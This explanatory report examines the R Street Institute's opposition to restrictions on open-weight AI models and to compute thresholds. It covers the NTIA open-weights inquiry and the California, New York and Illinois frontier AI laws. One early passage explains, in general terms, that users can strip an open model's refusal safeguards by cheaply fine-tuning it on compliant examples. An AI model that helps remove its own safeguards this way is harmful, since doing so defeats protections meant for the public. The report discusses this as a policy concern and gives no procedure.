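# The R Street Institute on open-source AI and compute thresholds

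## What are open-weight models and compute thresholds, and what is R Street?

The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2023 its staff have used studies, letters, testimony and regulatory filings to oppose restrictions on publishing the weights of advanced artificial intelligence models (the numbers a model learns in training) and laws that attach duties to a model based on how much computing power was used to train it. Both approaches gained support in 2023 and 2024, while the White House, the European Union and California were writing rules for "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the same period, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was running an inquiry into open weights.

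A model can fall above or below the legal compute thresholds whether its weights are public or secret.

### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model of this kind consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the program's outputs better fit the training data. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and the hardware can run the model.

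A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers. Users send requests to those servers and receive answers, so the company can log requests, close accounts, add filters, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the model down.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. Its developer loses most of that control. Deleting the download page does nothing about the copies already on other people's disks, so there is no recall. There is no monitoring either, because the requests never reach the developer. (A licence can forbid certain uses, but somebody has to notice a breach before anybody can enforce it.)

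Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters, which a user can leave out. Others are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A user can undo this with a little further training, called fine-tuning, on examples where the model complies. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training run, and the difference in cost is greatest for the largest models, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that the Institute for Law & AI has republished.

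Other people benefit a lot from the same loss of control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A small firm can fine-tune it for a language or trade the developer ignored, using the same technique that strips out safeguards. Nobody can withdraw the version a product depends on. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, whereas with a closed model they can usually only send questions and study the answers.

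But inspecting the weights does not reveal what data the developer used, and nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights the way a programmer reads source code. Many people therefore object to calling open-weight models "open source", a software term meaning that the human-readable code is available. R Street usually uses the phrase "open-source AI", mostly for models that are only open-weight.

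### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

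A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European Union's threshold and a bit over a third of the American ones.

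The developer chooses N, D and the hardware before the run begins. For example, 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer therefore knows in advance whether a planned model will cross the threshold, and an outsider with access to the records can check afterwards. A test for dangerous abilities can't give this advance notice, because the model has to be trained before anyone can test it. A law that requires precautions to be in place by the time the model exists must therefore use a quantity that is known earlier.

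Compute thresholds rely on a link between compute and danger, which comes from what researchers call scaling laws. As training compute grows, along with data and model size, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds* cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be, but a much poorer guide to which particular abilities it will have. The article accordingly recommends a modest role for thresholds, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and calls for a mechanism to update the number.

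Compute thresholds are also attractive because models large enough to cross them are expensive to train. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training a model costs $7–10 million at 10^25 operations and $70–100 million at 10^26. Few start-ups and no ordinary university department will cross a threshold that high. However, the estimate dates from 2024, and a dollar buys more computation every year.

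There is no agreed standard for what to count when measuring a model's training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, broad dataset. The EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

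### The thresholds in law

| Measure | Compute test | Further test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | None, but regulators can also use other criteria | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
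| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027; many duties start in 2028 |

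President Biden set the first of these thresholds in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers above the threshold to report to the federal government. Executive Order 14148 revoked the first order, as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025) confirms.

In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and faces extra duties unless its provider can show otherwise. Harned notes that the European Commission can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California leaves such changes to its Legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Department of Technology must instead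 conduct a yearly review, the first due by January 1, 2027, and can only recommend changes. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply.

On SB 1047, Harned presents the compute and cost tests as alternatives. The bill that reached the governor required both.

SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each release, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If such a developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for catastrophic risks, which the law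 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer chooses the methods, and the law doesn't require anyone to approve the model before release.

SB 53 does not forbid open release either. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits publishing weights well, so an open release triggers the same report as a closed one. The security provisions concern unreleased weights. Incident reporting is awkward for open releases because the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer of them.

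New York's law was stricter as first passed. It barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version close to SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue tests and no training-cost test, but shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers have until January 1 to register with the state, and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce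 RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with a law signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold will not stay limited to the same few companies.

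California may make further changes. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed of the session. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. But Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on "kill switches" to shut models down. Kill switches are hard to reconcile with open weights for the same reason that recalls are.

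### R Street and permissionless innovation

Staff who left the Heartland Institute, a conservative group best known for disputing climate science, founded R Street in 2012. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so gifts to it are tax-deductible and it may not campaign for candidates. It must make its annual tax returns public. These show total income and spending, but the public copies can omit donors' names, so readers can't rely on them to learn whether companies with a stake in AI policy help pay for the work. Private foundations must list the grants they make, and outsiders can trace some of the money through those lists.

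The R Street writers most relevant to this report are Adam Thierer and Haiman Wong. Thierer works on technology and innovation policy, and came to R Street from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Wong works on cybersecurity, and looks at open models in terms of what they do for attackers and defenders.

Thierer's starting point is permissionless innovation, an idea that predates the current debate and is the title of a book that the Mercatus Center published. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that the best default for AI is to leave people generally free to research and develop new capabilities without asking permission, and to deal with harms as they appear. The rival default is the precautionary principle, which Thierer describes as restricting innovation until a regulator has approved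 it. The purest form of this principle in the study is a proposal from two legal scholars to treat AI systems as unlawful by default, so that developers would have to show a system was harmless before releasing it.

The argument against precaution is that blocking a technology does unseen harm and stops people from learning. The harm includes products that never arrive, higher prices and jobs that never exist. Learning stops because societies find out how to make a technology safe and useful largely by trying it and making mistakes. Thierer cites nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation as fields where American regulation cut that learning short. The argument is about where the burden of proof should lie, and it leaves plenty of room for rules once a harm has appeared. Thierer also calls "safety by design" a sensible aim, and would pursue it through "soft law": professional norms,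 voluntary standards and informal agreements.

Thierer allows exceptions to the default. He writes that precautionary rules "may be needed for specific AI applications that pose serious risks", and gives the example of pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He takes a different approach to autonomous weapons, which the study discusses separately. In its summary, he wants the United States to keep working with other countries on threatening uses of AI and robotics, while making sure that it has the same capabilities as its adversaries.

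The exception is for *applications*, and a compute threshold applies to a model before anyone has chosen an application. That difference matters, but it doesn't make every threshold precautionary in Thierer's sense. A rule requiring a regulator's approval to train a model above a certain size would plainly be precautionary, and the study mentions such proposals. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act instead use a threshold to decide which developers must publish documents and report incidents, and developers that do both can release any model they like.

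Open weights also challenge permissionless innovation, because dealing with harms as they appear works best when somebody can still change the product. The developer of a closed model can do this, but the developer of an open one can only publish a better version and ask people to switch, and people who want the old one for bad reasons will keep it. Permissionless innovation then depends on punishing misuse and strengthening defences, or on the harm turning out to be small.

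## What did R Street tell the NTIA, and what did the agency decide?

### The LLaMA letter

R Street defended open release before the NTIA asked about it. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within days, anyone could download the full model from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asking how Meta had assessed the risk.

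The senators wrote that open models could help make AI safe and stop a few companies from dominating it, but they accused Meta of carelessness. They said it had apparently made no meaningful assessment of what would happen if the model leaked, and had done little to stop it from helping with crime. For example, LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. In their letter, the senators asked Meta nine questions, including whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers query it there.

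In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of "the politics of intimidation". He said the senators weren't saying they would regulate Meta, but there was an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure companies that host open models or do business with their developers next, which would regulate open source without any formal rule.

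The "or else" was real enough, since a day after the letter Senator Hawley's office proposed, in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, that anyone working on generative AI models should need a licence. But Meta went ahead with plans for a commercial release, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, and published Llama 2 in July. Thierer's remarks also don't address the senators' question of whether a company should assess the risks before a release it cannot undo. A company can assess the risks and still decide to publish.

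Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, gave VentureBeat a better defence of Meta. He said that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better open model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. This argument depends on how capable a model is and what else is available, so it might not hold for a later model.

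### What the NTIA asked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back. The NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs, or could easily be made to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

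Officials wanted advice because they saw both large benefits and large risks in these models. The agency asked how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one, how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other software, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public. It also asked whether a compute cutoff, such as the order's 10^26 operations, was a useful long-term way to identify risky models. Commenters could skip any question.

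### R Street's filing

Thierer responded for R Street on March 20 with *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2024). He mainly asks the government to let open-source systems develop "without arbitrary limitations on their capabilities". He doesn't mention compute thresholds or give a FLOP figure, and he doesn't answer the NTIA's question about the 10^26 cutoff. R Street has criticised compute thresholds at length in other writings.

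Thierer begins with an apparent contradiction. In 2023 the NTIA had opened an inquiry into AI accountability, partly because critics found the big companies' closed models too opaque. Now it was asking whether open models were too transparent and too widely available. He has a point, because a rule against publishing weights would remove one of the few ways outsiders can examine a model. But the two concerns differ. Accountability requires information about a model, which a company can supply through documents and audits while keeping the weights private. The concern about open weights is that anyone can run and alter the model.

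Thierer goes on to argue that because nobody knows the right amount of openness, the government should practise "technological agnosticism" and favour neither open nor closed systems. But it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. A law that held every developer responsible for what users do with its model would formally treat open and closed developers the same, but only closed developers could monitor their users and cut off their access. Thierer might reasonably call that law biased against open models, and an opponent could reply that exempting open models would be a subsidy.

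Thierer next argues that many of the feared misuses are older than AI. Books, magazines, blogs and videos have described how to build weapons, and misinformation goes back to the printing press. Thierer concedes that open models could make these problems worse, but says they could also help solve them.

A group of researchers, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, turned the same thought into a test. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) urges the NTIA to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. An assessor would:

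1. say who might do what harm, and how;
2. describe the attacks and defences that already exist;
3. look for evidence that open models make the harm worse;
4. ask how well defences could adapt;
5. state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers reviewed studies of seven risks. For six, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk. Most of the studies had skipped steps such as checking what people could already do without the model, so this finding doesn't show that the risks were small. For the seventh, child sexual abuse material, a complete analysis did show a marginal risk that nobody had adequately addressed. The researchers' own preliminary assessment also found a considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

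That is a problem for Thierer's argument, which covers only weapons and misinformation. Sexual abuse imagery is also older than AI, and open models have still made the problem worse. You can't tell from a harm's long history how much a new tool adds to it. However, the researchers broadly agree with R Street about the remedy. They think it may be best to act downstream of the weights, and they warn against burdens that fall harder on open developers than on rich closed ones.

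Thierer also worries about small developers. The filing quotes Ben Brooks, who wrote that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could never comply with a system of licences and approvals before release. This is a convincing objection to licensing in general, but the NTIA was asking about models with tens of billions of weights, which small developers rarely train. Licensing would hurt most of them indirectly. They build on the large models that companies like Meta give away, and would have nothing comparable if licensing stopped Meta from publishing.

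### Falcon and the fear of falling behind

Thierer tells the NTIA that its inquiry "is framed improperly", because "the greatest danger of all" would be for the United States to lack these capabilities. He argues that American rules bind only American developers, so if they make open development difficult, talent and investment will move abroad, leaving the country poorer and less secure. He points to China, where the start-up 01.AI had reached a valuation of $1 billion, but the filing's main example is Falcon.

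On July 18, 2023, Meta announced Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters (weights). The filing describes it as the biggest open-source model yet. On September 6, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Thierer writes that America's supremacy in open models had therefore lasted less than two months, at least as measured in parameters.

That qualification matters a great deal. Llama 2 wasn't the largest open model when it came out. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, had 176 billion parameters and was much less capable. Three days before Thierer filed, Elon Musk's xAI had published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, so by this measure the United States had already regained the lead.

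The NTIA's final report gives an even clearer example. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks with about a ninth as many parameters. The 6 × N × D rule of thumb helps explain how. Meta trained the older model on 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, which works out to 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively. The smaller model therefore used nearly as much training compute as the larger one.

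Falcon shows that a well-funded institute in a small country could train a large model and give it away, and that no American rule would have prevented it. That is probably enough for Thierer's argument, even though Falcon doesn't show that America lost a lead in anything important.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a closed American model is also an American capability, so the country can have the technology without publishing it. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point in his own filing, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He argues that open weights do nothing special for American security, because foreigners can download them too. Adversaries may even gain more than Americans do, because they start from weaker models and a download gets them around the chip export controls meant to stop them from training strong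 ones. Leading Chinese labs had already used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well.

Withers suggests encouraging the release of American models that are level with China's best or slightly ahead, because foreign developers who rely on them may put less effort into their own. He suggests discouraging the release of the most advanced models. This strategy only works while America leads. It would also require someone to decide which models are too advanced, and Thierer doesn't want the government to decide that.

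### Voluntary standards and the encryption precedent

For safety, Thierer again relies on soft law, this time through multistakeholder processes in which companies, researchers, civil society and government set voluntary standards together, with law as a backstop. His template is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST issues its frameworks in numbered versions and can revise them much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Thierer adds that policy should focus on bad actors and bad outputs, not on the underlying model.

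The filing also endorses six practices for open-source developers from a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs. One is to take a stand on unethical uses "and enforce it". Open-weight developers can do little to enforce this, and Thierer acknowledges "significant challenges" in constraining how people use a model after its release. Voluntary standards can improve the conduct of developers who want to behave well, but they have little effect on users who download the weights to misuse them, who were the NTIA's main worry.

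The filing ends with a warning about the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition subject to export controls. It did the same with powerful computers. The government eventually relented, and encryption now protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts. Later that month, Thierer warned in the R Street essay *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution* that licensing open models would bring back these "crypto wars". R Street had just signed a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary that raised similar concerns about licensing and export controls.

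The comparison with encryption is a good one for enforcement, because anyone can copy weights or encryption code across a border, and foreign developers can supply what American ones are barred from supplying. There is also a legal parallel, since some courts have given open-source software First Amendment protection and some commenters told the NTIA that weights deserve the same.

It is weaker on safety. Withers points out that publishing ordinary software lets more people find and fix its flaws. Publishing weights helps less, because isolating a particular fault in them is impractical. More importantly, even a model that works perfectly can be useful to a criminal who strips out its safeguards. Encryption also helps criminals hide what they do, but it mainly protects people, and nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of the most capable models. Controls on powerful computers have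 also returned. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Withers notes that officials cited dual-use foundation models as a reason when they updated the rules in 2023.

### What the agency decided

The NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but watch for danger and keep the ability to act.

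The NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test and made it stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater than that of closed models and of other technologies. Future models also had to add to the risk from open models already in circulation, which can't be withdrawn. The agency found that no model at that time, open or closed, helped more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. That supported what Thierer had said about books and blog posts, though the agency expected that future models might be different.

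R Street got the result it most wanted, which was no restrictions. The agency also agreed with R Street that many risks are best handled downstream of the weights, and that restrictions work poorly unless other countries adopt them too. There is little basis for crediting R Street's filing with these outcomes, because the Stanford and Princeton researchers had asked for the marginal-risk test by name, and the NTIA says commenters generally agreed with that test.

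R Street had less success on the government's role. The agency rejected both a hands-off policy and one of actively promoting openness, because they would leave the government less able to understand the risks or respond to them. It recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures and, "if appropriate", compel them. It also recommended keeping other measures in reserve, including bans on publishing certain weights and mandatory licensing before release, which R Street had spent much of its filing opposing. The agency gave compute a small role, as a rough first filter to use alongside other measures.

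An appendix gives an example of how officials might decide. If a model would let someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the same weapon required a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing.

NTIA staff also recognized that if the government waited for evidence, proof of danger might arrive only after the dangerous weights were public. They proposed testing the leading closed models first, because open ones tend to match them months or years later. They called this interval the "policymaking runway". Testing closed models first addresses the recall problem better than anything in R Street's filing, because people can learn by trial and error on models that somebody can still switch off. But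 the government needs staff and access to run the tests, and the agency admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### The AI Action Plan

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration asked for advice on a new AI Action Plan, and R Street filed twice in March 2025. In the broader filing, Thierer wrote that the administration "must ensure" open-source providers play a major role in American AI. That goes further than the agnosticism of 2024. One reason for the change was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open model R1 had alarmed Washington that January. Thierer argued that if America restricted its own open models, Chinese ones would fill the gap. He also warned against overreach on export controls.

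Brandon Pugh and Haiman Wong wrote the other filing, on cybersecurity and privacy (R Street Institute, 2025). They propose voluntary guidelines instead of licensing, and liability shields that would be broadest for developers of low-risk open models. The guidelines could include rigorous testing before release, which is close to what the two senators had wanted from Meta. Pugh and Wong prefer secure deployment to blanket bans, and cite Microsoft, which ran R1 on isolated servers so that researchers could try it safely. Yet they also recommend "exploring necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek", without saying what those restrictions would be. Keeping R1 off American computers would be hard for the same reason R Street gives about restricting American weights, which is that the files have already been widely copied.

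The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), open models have "unique value" for innovation and "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan leaves the decision to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and promises a supportive environment for those who release them. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

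The plan also gives the NTIA the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, the agency had declined to recommend a policy of simply promoting openness. In *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, published the same day, R Street said the plan "aligns closely" with its priorities, and objected only to some regulation it considered unnecessary, such as a provision on ideological bias in language models. It didn't object to the government now favoring openness, though it might have in 2024. It warned that a future administration could easily undo the plan, and urged Congress to pass a law.

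## Why does R Street oppose compute thresholds, and do its objections hold?

R Street's objections to compute thresholds come mainly from Thierer's responses to other people's proposals: an open letter calling for a pause on large training runs, President Biden's executive order, and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Thierer sees them as parts of one campaign. In the Washington Examiner's *Senators aim to boost AI knowledge with study sessions on fast-growing technology*, he warned of an "all-out war on computation" at every level from apps and models down to chips and data centres. According to his publication list, he used the phrase again in the title of a September 2023 essay on an AI framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had written to Meta about LLaMA.

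These writings and a letter that R Street signed about SB 1047 contain four objections. None is that 10^26 FLOP is too high or too low, and Thierer and his co-signatories don't give a FLOP figure in any of these pieces.

### Outputs instead of capability

Thierer's main objection is that the law should judge AI systems by what they do. His June 2023 paper for R Street, *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, argues for rules about "system outcomes instead of system inputs or design". He thinks rules about inputs turn into guesswork about worst cases, and that every inspection of a dataset or model gives somebody a chance to delay or politicise it. He made the same point against Biden's order that October in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. After the veto of SB 1047, he wrote in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* that the bill had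 treated the creation of powerful computational systems "as inherently risky".

Thierer says American law already regulates AI by outcomes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices, courts hear negligence and product liability claims, and in February 2023 the road safety regulator ordered a recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which required updating more than 300,000 cars. Not all of these examples support his argument. The FDA approves devices before anyone can sell them, which is the precautionary approach he opposes elsewhere. The recall was practical because Tesla could still update every car, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update every copy.

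The principle is that rules should apply to particular uses and should wait for evidence of harm. The second part seems to matter more to Thierer. Colorado's 2024 AI law regulates particular uses, such as decisions on who gets a job or a loan, but he still objects that it raises many of the same concerns as SB 1047.

In the letter *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the R Street Institute and seven other groups say that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and that developers can't completely control what users do. But the bill required "reasonable care", which is much less than complete control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters replied that this standard echoed existing law and that the bill mostly formalised safety commitments most developers had already made.

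*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-developed defence of thresholds, accepts part of Thierer's principle. It agrees that compute is a crude proxy for risk and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter. A developer whose planned training run exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks, and the results would help determine what happens next. This is meant to give regulators advance notice of such models and make companies spend enough on understanding them. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions to start at the threshold, provided regulators can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

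Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests track risk better than compute thresholds do, but the tests are harder to run and come later. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a threshold as a filter, every new model would need expensive testing, which many start-ups couldn't afford. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to test models directly, but it is less effective against R Street, which would rather not require the tests at all.

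So the disagreement is mostly about whether to wait for harm before regulating. If the first serious misuse of a model is likely to be small and correctable, Thierer's approach is cheaper and people learn more from it. If that misuse could kill many people, a law that responds only after harm occurs would come too late to save them. The coalition calls such harms theoretical, but that claim needs evidence too.

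Thierer has some support on the narrower question of what to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls model-based regulation "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. It also warns that rules about uses can burden developers indirectly, since compliance costs deter customers.

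### An arbitrary number

In the veto essay, Thierer says SB 1047 set "an arbitrary threshold" for powerful models. He doesn't explain what makes it arbitrary.

Every threshold is arbitrary in one sense. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compare a compute threshold to a speed limit in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments that the Institute for Law & AI published as their personal views. Nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour, but governments still have to choose a number. The comparison answers the complaint about exactly where the line falls, but it doesn't show that compute is the right thing to measure. It is weaker on that question because a car at 65 is about as dangerous this year as last year, while the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

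Two open-weight models show the problem. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the earlier example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released V3 five months after it, in December 2024, and the same rule of thumb gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of Llama's compute. That puts V3 below even the European Union's threshold, which Llama crosses. Yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. R1, the model that alarmed policymakers in Washington in January 2025, is V3 with some further training that took comparatively little compute.

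(V3 actually has 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the rule has to follow the arithmetic that the computer really does. Someone who put in all 671 billion would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that V3 had crossed the European line.)

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure this kind of progress by training models on combinations of each year's public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, so the figure may be quite different for frontier models.

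Training after the main run creates another gap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original amount. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. They still recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later training used so little compute. That advice is less sound now that developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. SB 53 does count this later training, but adding a few percent to the total won't reflect an improvement worth ten times the compute.

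Developers also have a strong incentive to widen these gaps. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally put up with those rules because they want to grow, whereas AI companies would want to use less compute even without a law, because it costs them money.

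This argument is much better than calling thresholds "arbitrary", and Newsom (2024) made a version of it in his veto message. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 covered, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Thierer's essay on the veto quotes the end of that sentence, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but omits the beginning. The omitted part is awkward for R Street because the obvious way to fix a law that misses dangerous small models is to cover more models.

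Newsom shared R Street's complaint that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for "proactive guardrails". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Cloud prices and the power to revise

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it also cost more than $100 million at the "average market prices of cloud compute". The coalition objected that nobody could work out this average, because cloud companies negotiate individual prices and discounts.

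This objection has some merit. A run that uses 20,000 chips for 145 days, enough for 10^26 operations in the earlier example, takes about 70 million chip-hours. It costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and $91 million at $1.30, so the same run can fall above or below the cost threshold depending on which of two defensible prices is used.

But the signatories exaggerate when they call the calculation "difficult to impossible". The final bill relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost. And because a model had to meet both the compute and cost tests to be covered, the cost test could only exempt models. Removing it would have given developers above 10^26 certainty only by covering them all, which the coalition presumably did not want. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws avoid the problem by using annual revenue, which companies already calculate, to determine which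 developers have heavier duties.

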